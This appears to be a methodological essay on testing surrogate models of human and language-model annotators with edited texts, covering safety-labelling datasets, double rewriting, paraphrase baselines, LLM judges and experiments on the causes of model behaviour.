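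This is good evidence that the method can recover a large difference from labels alone, and it is the team's only check with a known right answer. But it was an easy case, because the texts came from a category about drugs and weapons and the vocabulary had plenty of concepts for both. Many texts presumably dealt with only one of the two topics, and Alice and Bob would often have disagreed on those.

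A third annotator, Carol, who objects to weapons only when the answer explains how to make or use them, would be harder to model. If nearly all the weapons texts contain such explanations, her labels will hardly differ from those of someone who objects to any weapon, and the surrogate may learn the wrong rule. A fourth, Dan, objects to weapons except in fiction. Neither kind of surrogate can represent his policy directly, because neither allows a concept to make a text safer.

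### Editing the texts

Held-out labels can't separate Carol from someone who objects to all weapons, but edits can. The team's test had four steps.

1. Take a text that the annotator labelled unsafe.
2. Use the surrogate to identify the concepts that contributed to its own prediction of "unsafe".
3. Have GPT-4o edit the text as little as possible to remove or alter those concepts.
4. Compare the surrogate's and the annotator's labels for the edited text.

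A successful edit changes the surrogate's label by definition. If the annotator still labels the edited text "unsafe", the team concludes that the surrogate relied on spurious features.

The edits changed a large proportion of the annotators' labels from unsafe to safe, and edits based on regression surrogates changed more labels than edits based on rules. The surrogates and annotators gave the same label to most of the edited texts. Rules matched the GPT annotators better than regression did, while regression was the better match for the Qwen annotators. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that their surrogates capture "causally relevant features of annotator decision-making, not just correlates".

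GPT-4o's regression surrogate for BeaverTails shows the effect of such an edit. It gives "weaponry" a weight of 1.328 and "instruction" a weight of 0.274. The published list of weights doesn't include the bias term, so the figures below use −1.0 purely for illustration.

| Concepts in the text | *z* | Probability of "unsafe" | Surrogate's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponry and instruction | 0.602 | 0.65 | Unsafe |
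| Instruction only | −0.726 | 0.33 | Safe |
| Weaponry only | 0.328 | 0.58 | Unsafe |

Removing the weaponry flips the surrogate's label. If GPT-4o also relabels the edited text as safe, the trial counts as a match.

But the edits often changed more than one thing. In one published example, the original answer explains how to send a bomb to a friend without being caught. The editor turned the bomb into a gift and the ingredients into wrapping paper and tape, and GPT-4o changed its label to safe. This edit removed both the weapon and the harmful instructions. As shown in the first section, even a surrogate that looks only for weapons gets a perfect match rate on such edits.

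The edited answer, now about wrapping and sending a gift, still advises the sender not to store all the materials together, "in case someone discovers them", and to spread the components over several shipments. One of GPT-4o's twelve rules labels a text unsafe whenever it contains evasion techniques. If the embedding still registered that concept in the edited text, the rule gave the wrong label, because GPT-4o rated the edited text safe.

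In another example, the editor took an outline of how to make an illegal drug and replaced the names of the ingredients and methods with vague phrases. GPT-4o changed its label to safe even though the first sentence still named the drug. The label seems to have depended on how specific the answer was, not just on its subject. The heaviest weights in GPT-4o's surrogate are on subjects such as weaponry, substances and explosives.

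When the annotator and the surrogate both label every original text unsafe, and the edits flip the surrogate's label by design, the two agree after an edit exactly when the annotator's label flips too. The match rate then measures how often the editor made a text look safe to the annotator. Replacing every text with a soup recipe would have given a match rate close to 100 per cent for every surrogate, good or bad. An edit too weak to change either label also counts as a match, because both labels stay "unsafe".

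### Features that the edits cannot find

The edits start from the surrogate's own concepts, so they can show that one of those concepts is spurious but can't reliably reveal a feature the surrogate has missed.

Suppose the surrogate in the table above models an annotator who cares only about harmful instructions. Removing the instructions but keeping the weapon would reveal the mismatch, because the annotator's label would flip while the surrogate's probability would fall only to 0.58, too little to flip its label. An editor told to change the surrogate's label will remove the weapon instead. If the editor also removes the instructions, both labels flip and the surrogate passes the test.

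No edit targets a concept with a weight of zero or a feature outside the 483 concepts. An edit can therefore reveal a missed feature only by accident, when it flips the annotator's label but not the surrogate's. A surrogate could miss half of an annotator's reasons for calling texts unsafe and still match the annotator on every edited text.

The choice of texts makes this worse. Step 2 explains a prediction of "unsafe", so it cannot be applied to texts that the surrogate labelled safe. The rules fitted to Qwen3-4B predicted "safe" for 53 per cent of the BeaverTails texts that the annotator labelled unsafe. Those are the texts where features missed by the surrogate are most likely to have affected the annotator's label.

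One of the published examples may be an accident of this kind. The original answer is a recipe for a petrol bomb. The editor left the recipe unchanged and added a note at the end, which described it as fiction and warned readers not to try it. GPT-4o changed its label from unsafe to safe. Oesterling and colleagues rightly list this as a failure of the editor, but it may also have exposed a feature that their surrogates can't represent. The whole recipe was still there, and with non-negative weights an extra concept can't lower the score. The surrogate's label could have changed only if the note had pushed a concept such as "weaponry" off the text's list, which would be a quirk of the cut-off.

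In the regression surrogate of Qwen3-4B, "precaution" has a weight of +0.059, so a warning may even count slightly against a text. This is probably because dangerous recipes tend to come with advice to be careful, as the petrol-bomb recipe did.

A single changed label proves little, but other work also suggests that reassuring phrases affect GPT-4o's safety judgments. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed language models two copies of the same answer, one with an apology and a refusal added to the front, and asked them to pick the safer copy or declare a tie. GPT-4o picked the apologetic copy far more often, by a margin of 83 percentage points. The effect could be smaller when GPT-4o labels a single answer safe or unsafe instead of comparing two. Still, the assumption that nothing makes a text safer looks doubtful for this annotator.

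Other surrogates don't make that assumption. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract rules that list a model's reasons for a label and anything in the text that counts against that label. For example, a model flags a question about cutting the heads off fish because of the cutting and despite the cooking. On BeaverTails, their rules agreed with two safety classifiers on 71 and 73 per cent of texts. These figures don't show that the rules are worse than Annotator Policy Models, because the annotators and the selection of texts were different.

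Finding features that the surrogate missed requires choosing edits based on the text rather than the surrogate. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* to check the explanations that language models give for their answers. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and then change or remove them one at a time, whether or not the tested model's explanation mentioned them. They collected 50 answers to every version to avoid mistaking chance variation for an effect.

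One of their medical questions describes a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned her vital signs but never her mental state on arrival. Yet changing her mental state in the question affected its answers more (0.32) than changing her vital signs (0.07), on a scale where zero means no change. A tester who edited only what the explanations mentioned would have missed the larger effect.

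The same procedure would work for Annotator Policy Models, but it would require many labels. A text with ten concepts would need ten edits, and with 50 repeats of each, the annotator would have to give 500 labels, which is practical for a language model but not for a person. The procedure would also miss any feature that the model drawing up the list had left out.

A check that takes less work is to write a new text that keeps the surrogate's concepts and discards everything else. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls an explanation sufficient if the features it marks as important are enough to reproduce the output. For the surrogate in the table, a tester could write a museum leaflet with instructions for polishing antique swords. The leaflet contains both weaponry and instruction, so the surrogate gives it a probability of 0.65. If the annotator labels it safe, the two concepts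 are not enough, and something else about the original texts must have mattered.

Incomplete edits can also do harm as training data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using edited examples of only one kind. A model trained on edits that inserted words reached 79.3 per cent accuracy on new edits of that kind. On edits that swapped one word for another, it reached 67.8 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for a model trained on ordinary examples. Training on changes to only one real feature had apparently led the model to neglect others.

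### Other reasons for a label to change

Even where the surrogate and annotator both changed to "safe", the surrogate's concepts may not be why the annotator changed. The test starts with texts that the annotator labelled unsafe, so some labels would have changed without any edit. For example, an annotator might always label 400 of 1,000 texts unsafe and another 400 safe, and label the remaining 200 unsafe half the time. The first round would give 500 unsafe labels. If the annotator labelled those 500 texts again, unchanged, about 50 (10 per cent) would come back as safe. About 50 of the other texts would change from safe to unsafe if relabelled, but a tester who follows only the first 500 wouldn't see them.

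For language models, relabelling can explain some of the flips but probably not most of them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their comparisons at a setting meant to make the output repeatable, and 3.1 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts changed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used a setting that allows more variation and found that repeated labels were generally less stable on harder tasks. Stability also differed greatly between models, with the Qwen2.5 family among the more stable.

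Rewording may account for more of the change in verdicts. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models, including GPT-4o-mini, sometimes gave different safety verdicts on paraphrases or translations of the same answer. The next section covers paraphrase baselines, which measure how much of a change comes from rewording alone.

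The editor is a more serious concern. It received the text, the list of concepts present and a written version of the surrogate, with instructions to change the surrogate's prediction. It could do this by cleaning up the whole text. The editor was GPT-4o, which had also drawn up the vocabulary and was one of the five annotators. When GPT-4o edits a text to make it safe, it is likely to label the result safe as an annotator, whatever the surrogate predicts.

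The difference between rules and regression may also come from the editor, GPT-4o. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that regression surrogates led to more flips because a language model can interpret a list of weights more easily than a set of rules. If so, the test partly measures how well GPT-4o interpreted each surrogate, and a surrogate with a lower match rate isn't necessarily a worse copy of the annotator.

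The published surrogates also raise doubt about whether the test can tell one annotator from another. Weaponry, substances, explosives, drug consumption methods, evasion techniques and drug acquisition are the six heaviest concepts in the BeaverTails regressions for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, though their order differs. Edits based on either surrogate would probably be similar. A tester could swap the surrogates and have Qwen3-4B judge texts edited to suit GPT-4o's. If the match rate stayed as high, it would show only that both surrogates had picked up what language models in general label unsafe, whereas the method is meant to show how annotators differ.

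Oesterling and colleagues report no control edits. At a minimum, the test needs texts reworded without changing the surrogate's concepts, and texts with a zero-weight concept removed. If few labels changed on these texts but many changed on the targeted edits, the changes could be attributed to the surrogate's concepts. Without that comparison, the matches don't justify calling the concepts "causally relevant".

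These results do support a weaker claim. If a surrogate had relied on the length of the answers or a habit of phrasing, its edits would have changed things the annotators didn't care about, and most labels would probably have stayed "unsafe". Most of them changed, so the concepts seem to point to roughly the right parts of the texts, at least for these five language models. Together with the result for Alice and Bob, this makes an Annotator Policy Model a sensible source of guesses about what an annotator reacts to, though each guess still needs to be tested with its own edit.

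The edits for which the surrogate mispredicted the annotator's label deserve more attention than they got. If the editor did remove a concept and the annotator still labelled the text unsafe, the surrogate had put too much weight on that concept. A list of such cases would show which of the surrogate's rules to distrust.

### The human raters

The team also applied the method to human raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by the same 123 people. The users often try to provoke the chatbot, and the raters had to judge only its last response. The team drew up a new vocabulary of 54 concepts for these conversations. Some describe what the user or the chatbot does, such as "user: seeking information" or "model: changing the subject". A small Qwen model marked which concepts were present.

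The team then fitted rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to labels from safety experts. Some raters' rules suggested that they had judged the whole conversation, and so labeled a harmless response unsafe when the user's message was harmful. Other raters seemed to object when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The team treats judging the whole conversation as a misunderstanding of the task, and the other two patterns as signs that the guidelines were vague.

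All three readings are plausible, and someone who runs a labelling project would want to know about them. But the raters never saw an edited conversation, so the evidence is of the same kind as held-out accuracy. Provocative user messages and evasive chatbot replies tend to occur together, so a rater who objects to the message may give nearly the same labels as one who objects to the evasion. The fitted rules could therefore be wrong about which one a rater objects to.

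The labels also vary in quality. The dataset's creators flagged 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues included those 19, since they used 43,050 ratings, or 350 for each of the 123 raters. Fitted rules look just as orderly when the rater was careless.

Groups of raters also got surrogates, based on the majority label within each group. One rule unique to Millennials covered conversations in which the chatbot responds to a false claim by being kind and changing the subject. In one such conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

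To check that such rules reflect real differences, the team took the texts that group *A* labelled unsafe and group *B* labelled safe, and measured how many of them *A*'s own rules explained:

unique rule contribution = (disputed texts on which *A*'s unique rules apply and no shared rule does) ÷ (all disputed texts)

The formula leaves out texts on which the groups agree, so a high value shows that the unique rules cover the disagreements, but not that they apply mainly to disagreements. For example, a unique rule that applied to every conversation would cover all the disputed texts that the shared rules didn't cover.

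The team also refitted the groups' regression surrogates 1,000 times on random samples of the data and found that most weights barely changed. This rules out some sampling flukes, but like held-out accuracy, it can't separate causes from correlates, because the samples keep the correlations of the full set.

Edits could settle whether a rater had judged the whole conversation or only the chatbot's response. A tester would make the user's message harmless and leave the response unchanged, choosing conversations in which the response still made sense. A rater who judged only the response should keep the same label, while a rater who judged the whole conversation should change it to safe. People also change their labels on unedited text, as the section on models of individual people describes, so each rater would have to see some of the conversations twice without any edit.

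## Making sure the edit changes only what it is meant to change

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a chatbot's reply asked the user to explain the term "task rabbit". The researchers told GPT-4o to make the reply positive and change nothing else, but the new reply explained what Task Rabbit is instead of asking. A reward model's score for the reply rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The cheerful tone may have raised the score, but answering the question may have too.

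Most unwanted changes are less obvious. GPT-4o corrects nearly every typo, whatever the instruction, and similar editors also change length and layout. If a label flips after such an edit, any of these changes could be the reason.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues account for unintended changes by editing the text twice. GPT-4o first rewrites a text to remove the attribute under study, then rewrites the result to put the attribute back. The tester compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. If GPT-4o always fixes typos, neither rewrite has any, so typos cannot explain a difference between their scores.

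Write *y* for the original text, *y*′ for the first rewrite, *y*″ for the second and *R* for the reward model's score. The effect of the attribute on one text is then:

*d* = *R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′) if the original has the attribute

*d* = *R*(*y*′) − *R*(*y*″) if the original lacks it

Either way, *d* is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. The average of *d* over all the texts estimates the attribute's overall effect. Reber and colleagues also average separately over texts that began with the attribute and texts that began without it, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

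The errors cancel under two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, *R* = *T* + *H*, in which *T* depends on the attribute and on things the editor never touches, and *H* depends on things the editor may change by accident. The other is that these accidental changes follow the same pattern whether the editor is adding the attribute or removing it. For a text that has the attribute, comparing the original with a single rewrite gives:

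*R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*′) = [*T*(with) − *T*(without)] + [*H*(*y*) − *H*(*y*′)]

The last bracket is the error, and it doesn't shrink as the number of texts grows. If every original has typos and every rewrite lacks them, the error has the same sign every time. With two rewrites the equation becomes:

*R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′) = [*T*(with) − *T*(without)] + [*H*(*y*″) − *H*(*y*′)]

Now both terms in the last bracket come from edited texts, so on average they are equal and the bracket is zero.

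Two film reviews from the paper show the difference. The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The researchers scrambled the spelling of 30 per cent of the words, only in reviews that started with a vowel.

| Review | Score of original | Score after one rewrite | Score after two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
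| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if the reward model penalized vowels. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

In the full experiment, too, the simple averages and the single rewrites showed a growing penalty for vowels as the researchers added more typos, while the double rewrites stayed near zero. In another test, the "reward model" was a sentiment classifier and the attribute was length. The researchers chose the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple averages followed this artificial correlation closely. The single rewrites stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double rewrites did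 not drift.

In both tests the right answer was roughly zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. A third test partly addresses this problem by measuring the effect of helpfulness, which ought to be positive, while the researchers strengthened the correlation between helpful and complex answers in the data. The double-rewrite estimate stayed positive and nearly constant, but nobody knew the true size of the effect, so the test cannot show that the estimate was accurate.

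For reward models in actual use, simple averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller effects of sentiment. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct biases in an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. Double rewriting showed less improvement over the earlier model than simple averages did, and indicated that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

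Both assumptions can fail. Suppose politeness adds three points to a clean text but only one point to a text full of typos. Double rewriting will give an estimate of three points, even if every original was full of typos, because it compares only clean texts. Or suppose the editor adds 20 words whenever it makes a text positive and none when it makes one negative. For a text that began positive, the positive rewrite is 20 words longer than the negative one, and double rewriting counts any reward for the extra length as a reward for positive sentiment.

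A second rewrite also can't remove an unintended change that appears and disappears with the attribute. One reply in the published samples lists vegetables that are "popular choices". GPT-4o changed this to "unpopular choices" when told to make the reply negative, then called the vegetables exciting options when told to make it positive again. The reward model's score went from 0.109 to 0.090 and back up to 0.107. The negative version is probably false as well as gloomier, and the error may have lowered the score.

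### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, accept that an edit will bring other changes with it and measure the effect those changes would have alone. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of the questions after the swap, and on 14.1 per cent when the researchers merely reworded a sentence in each question. The difference is well within chance, so the result of the swap is not evidence of gender bias.

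This paraphrase baseline has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. A small Llama model changed its advice on whether a patient could manage at home in 6 per cent of cases when Yang and colleagues reworded 5 per cent of the medical case, and in 14 per cent when they reworded 60 per cent. They therefore measured the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts came that close, they kept the nearest one that didn't exceed the target.

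They then repeated several tests of bias with this baseline.

| Edit | What the language model had to do | Result against paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's gender swapped | Diagnose (small model) | 14.9% of answers changed, against 14.1%; no clear difference |
| Patient's gender swapped | Diagnose (larger model) | 7.4% changed, against 6.0%; a small but significant difference |
| Gender or writing style changed | Give advice on 100 medical cases | 5 of 120 tests significant |
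| Race, gender or age changed | Make yes-or-no decisions about people | None of 14 contrasts significant |
| Gender swapped in a biography | Choose between professor and nurse | Clear bias: the female version made "professor" less likely |

In all five significant tests on the medical cases, the edit added exclamations and words like "really", and the model was the smaller Llama. The original study of those cases had concluded that both gender and style influenced the models.

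A method that dismisses so many findings might be too strict, so the researchers tested it on an effect that had to be there. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer flipped in 87 per cent of cases, 84 points more than with paraphrases. They also made the patient a year older, which should not change the answer, and found almost no effect beyond the baseline.

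They also checked whether editing the medical cases changed a model's answers more than they varied when it was asked the same unedited question repeatedly. This was true for 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Only two of those 14 also showed more change than paraphrasing produced, although the two comparisons used somewhat different statistics. Relabelling unedited texts therefore can't replace paraphrasing them.

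The paraphrases may change the meaning. In one published example, a patient's "somewhat intense" ache becomes "fairly intense" in the paraphrase, and a doctor might reasonably take the second patient a little more seriously. If this happens often, some of the flips the paraphrases cause are justified, the baseline is too high, and real effects of the edit don't exceed it. A result of "no clear difference" then means only that the edit didn't clearly cause more flips than these particular paraphrases.

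Paraphrases can also fail to match the edits in size. For gender edits, 98 per cent of the paraphrases were within the tolerance. The style edits often rewrote half the case or more, and most of their paraphrases changed too little text, which would make the effect of the style edits look slightly larger than it was.

### Why flip rates miss small effects

A flip rate only registers a change that crosses the line between two labels. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues get more information from each text by comparing the probabilities themselves. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If *P* is the set of probabilities before the edit, *Q* the set after it and *M* the average of the two, then:

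JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

The sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02, which is small. But if the edit produces this change consistently across texts and the paraphrases don't, a statistical test will detect it.

Effects must be much larger to be detected with flip rates. Suppose paraphrases flip 10 of 100 labels, and the edit's flips are unrelated to theirs. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With the strict threshold that Yang and colleagues used to allow for multiple tests, the edit would have to flip about 11 more labels than the paraphrases for the difference to be significant. The colourful style flipped 17 more labels on the question about managing at home, which was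 significant. It flipped six more on whether the patient should visit a clinic, which was not significant, although the JSD for that question was significant.

In simulations with effects of known size, JSD almost always detected moderate effects under conditions where the flip rate hardly ever did. When there was no effect, the tests gave false alarms about 4 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent.

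A consistent bias can produce very few flips, as it did with the biographies. Making the subject female lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. The scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few biographies were close enough to the line for a shift of 0.5 to flip them. If the scores followed a bell curve centred on the line, about 1 per cent would flip. The larger model flipped on 0.7 per cent more biographies after the gender swap than after a paraphrase.

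JSD ignores the direction of a shift, which is a weakness of its own. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 in all ten texts, while a paraphrase raises it to 0.6 in five and lowers it to 0.4 in the other five. The JSD is identical in every comparison, yet only the edit has a consistent effect. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues also estimated the direction of the shift, and that gave the clearest result.

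In the yes-or-no decisions about people, none of the 14 contrasts passed the comparison with paraphrases. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.0, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Paraphrases may have moved individual decisions just as far, but if they moved them in both directions, the average shift could still be a real effect of race. The result shows that the edits didn't cause unusually large changes, but not that the model treats the groups alike.

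### Edits written and checked by people

Before language models could edit reliably, researchers paid people to do it. The best-known example is CEBaB, the set of restaurant reviews described in the first section. Abraham and colleagues set a goal for each edit, such as making the service sound good, and had five workers judge what the edited text conveyed about the food, service, ambiance and noise. In 99 per cent of cases, most of the workers agreed that the edit had met its goal.

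To see how much depended on the editor, Abraham and colleagues gave 176 of the editing jobs to two people each. In most pairs, the ratings the two edits usually received differed by no more than one star. That is reassuring about the large effects, but a change in the service typically shifts the rating by about one star too.

The dataset also allows a rough comparison between the pool of raters, as the annotator, and a surrogate. The surrogate is BERT, a small language model from 2018 that Abraham and colleagues trained on the raters' star ratings. The figures are average changes in star rating when an edit changes an aspect from bad to good.

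| Aspect made good | Raters | BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | +0.06 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | +0.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | +0.34 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 |

The two sets of effects are in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues describe them as well aligned, but BERT overstated the effect of service by 45 per cent and of ambiance by 37 per cent. The raters' figures cover the whole dataset and BERT's presumably only the test reviews, so the small differences mean little. The two large ones suggest that BERT's estimates for service and ambiance include some of the effect of other things that tend to go with them.

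People also sometimes change more than they mean to. One published edit changes "hated" to "loved" in "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" It counts as an edit to the ambiance, because most judges thought the original conveyed bad ambiance and the edited version conveyed nothing about it. The usual rating rose from one star to five, but surely because the writer's whole verdict had changed, rather than the ambiance alone. The judges could confirm that the ambiance label had changed and the other three had not, but they had no label for the overall verdict. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) accordingly calls the CEBaB edits "approximate counterfactuals".

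In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that CEBaB, which is meant to test methods for explaining a model, rewards methods for imitating human editors. Methods that rely on edits by a language model do well on CEBaB, and they attribute this to people and language models both changing as few words as possible when they edit.

They instead generate both versions of a text from an explicit causal model. The researchers specify which features influence which others, then change one feature and update the ones that depend on it. If education influences work experience in the model, for example, changing a job applicant's education may also change their work experience. A language model then writes the new CV from the updated list of features, using the same template and persona as before and no randomness in its choice of words. This makes the intended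 change exact, but the texts are synthetic. It also tests something different from a minimal edit, since the label may now respond to the education, the experience or both. To test whether a surrogate has the right weight for education alone, a tester would still have to hold the experience fixed.

Recent projects combine machine editing with machine checking. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, the editor must leave even awkward phrasing unchanged and may mark an edit as impossible. If a rewrite fails a second model's check, a stronger model tries once to correct it, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. This removes bad edits, but the remaining texts are the ones that are easy to edit, and a surrogate may do better on those than on the rest.

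### Which model decides whether the label changed

When human labels are expensive, a tester can have another language model judge whether an edit has changed the correct label, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth or Twist?* that the judgement depends heavily on which model is used. Five language models edited news reports, film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their labels. Fifteen models then judged whether the labels had changed, and 90 people labelled a sample of the edited texts.

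A classifier that scores well on unedited texts can still misjudge edited ones. When a small Qwen model edited news reports, people found that 80 per cent had changed topic. With the same Qwen model as judge, the figure was about 60 per cent, and with a version of BERT trained on the dataset the reports came from, it was 35 per cent. On unedited reports, BERT was the more accurate of the two, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed and false detections) of 95 against Qwen's 79.

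Across the whole study, judges that were unrelated to the editor and had no extra training on the dataset tended to come closest to people. They were the closest match about twice as often as they were the furthest. Unrelated judges that did have such training were the closest about half as often as they were the furthest. But on the news reports just mentioned, Mistral-Large, which was unrelated and had no extra training, was further from people than BERT was. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points.

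The human figures are uncertain too. Each rests on 45 texts, so a figure of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the people agreed with one another only moderately. They also reported that all the edited sentence pairs from all five editors had changed label, which is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them.

Some edits had no clear label. One editor tried to turn a baseball report into business news by having the pitcher Randy Johnson strike out 14 "deals" in a match that took place partly in the stock market. Readers could reasonably call this either sport or business, so disagreement over the label is weak evidence about anyone's policy.

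### Testing an annotator and a surrogate on the same edits

A surrogate should be tested against the annotator's own label. If the annotator is a person, a language model's guess at that label is a second surrogate, not a standard. Outside judges are still useful for checking that an edit removed the right feature. They should be unrelated to the editor and, if possible, to the annotator. The test of Annotator Policy Models lacked this precaution, since GPT-4o was both the editor and one of the annotators.

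An edit that changes more than intended can still show that the surrogate mispredicts the annotator, because both label the same edited text. If one labels it "safe" and the other "unsafe", the surrogate's prediction is wrong. The unintended changes matter when the tester wants to identify the feature responsible for the disagreement.

Double rewriting can settle that when the annotator and the surrogate both rate all three versions of a text. For example, the original might be a polite answer with several typos, rated from 1 to 10. The annotator cares about politeness and ignores typos, while the surrogate responds to both.

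| Version | Annotator | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Original: polite, typos | 7 | 5 |
| Rewritten: not polite, typos gone | 4 | 5 |
| Rewritten again: polite, typos gone | 7 | 8 |

When the second rewrite restores politeness, the annotator's and the surrogate's ratings both rise by three points, so the surrogate does respond to politeness. Comparing the original only with the first rewrite would suggest otherwise, because the annotator's rating drops three points and the surrogate's doesn't change. The original and the second rewrite are both polite, and the annotator rates them the same, but the surrogate rates them three points apart. The surrogate must therefore be reacting to something the editor cleaned up. Reber and colleagues drop the original from their estimate, but it is worth keeping when testing a surrogate because it can expose a spurious feature that nobody had thought to edit.

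The paraphrase baseline needs a second set of labels from both the annotator and the surrogate. Suppose they agree on 200 original texts, and disagree on 40 of them after an edit that removes the weapon. If they also disagree on 30 after paraphrases that change as much text, most of the disagreement has nothing to do with weapons. The tester should then check whose labels changed. If it was mostly the surrogate's, the surrogate is too sensitive to wording. If it was mostly the annotator's, the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, or the annotator may be inconsistent, and relabelling some unedited texts would help tell which.

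Labels are too coarse to measure small effects. Finer measurements are harder to get from people, who don't report probabilities, so a tester can ask them for graded ratings or use the share of a panel that chooses each label. Many commercial language models don't provide probabilities either, but a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

The extra labels needn't cost much. With 100 texts, each in its original form, a paraphrase and two rewrites, there are 400 versions to label. Five ratings of each would cost $70 at the rate Abraham and colleagues paid, 35 cents per ten ratings. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 reviews rewritten twice. Labels become a serious expense when the annotator is a doctor or a trained safety rater, and then it makes more sense to test fewer features than to leave out the controls.

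## Predicting how a language model's answer changes when its input is edited

When the annotator is a language model, a tester can check predictions about thousands of edits at little cost. The tester can also repeat each question, thousands of times if needed, to tell the effect of an edit from random variation in the model's answers.

The 2023 test by Chen and colleagues measures the "counterfactual simulatability" of a model's explanations, or how well people can use them to predict the model's other answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, explaining that most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Across a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions based on GPT-4's explanations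 were right 81 to 84 per cent of the time.

Those figures don't measure how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same predictions without them. Later work, such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), compares predictions made with and without the explanation. Chen and colleagues also had language models write the related questions to fit each explanation. Questions written this way, like the edits for Annotator Policy Models, are unlikely to reveal a cause that the explanation leaves out.

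### How CHIVE finds causes

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use CHIVE, a system from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, to look for the causes of odd model behaviour by experiment. They study all kinds of odd behaviour, such as coding mistakes and invented file names, rather than labelling in particular. But predicting the effect of an edit is the same task that a surrogate faces, with the model under study in place of the annotator and whoever predicts its behaviour in place of the surrogate.

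One investigation began with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B usually described the range as if "max" were the upper limit.

CHIVE sampled 30 responses to the original prompt. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged a mistake in them and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it. The investigator then edited the prompt and collected 30 new responses, repeating this for typically 10 to 15 edits in all. A separate model applied the same question to every response, so the rates of the mistake can be compared across prompts.

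| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min (original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The names caused the mistake, mainly when both suggested limits. Opus also tested and ruled out other explanations. One was that the long animation script around the function caused the mistake, but the error rate was still 93 per cent when the function was shown alone.

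### From experiments to claims

A predictor judges up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out edits with effects in between. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the mistake from 26 responses in 30 to one in 30, a change of 83 points, so that claim counts as true.

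The gap between 15 and 50 points guards against chance. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a 50-point change is nearly four standard errors or more. The false claims are also reasonable guesses, because the investigator thought each one was worth testing.

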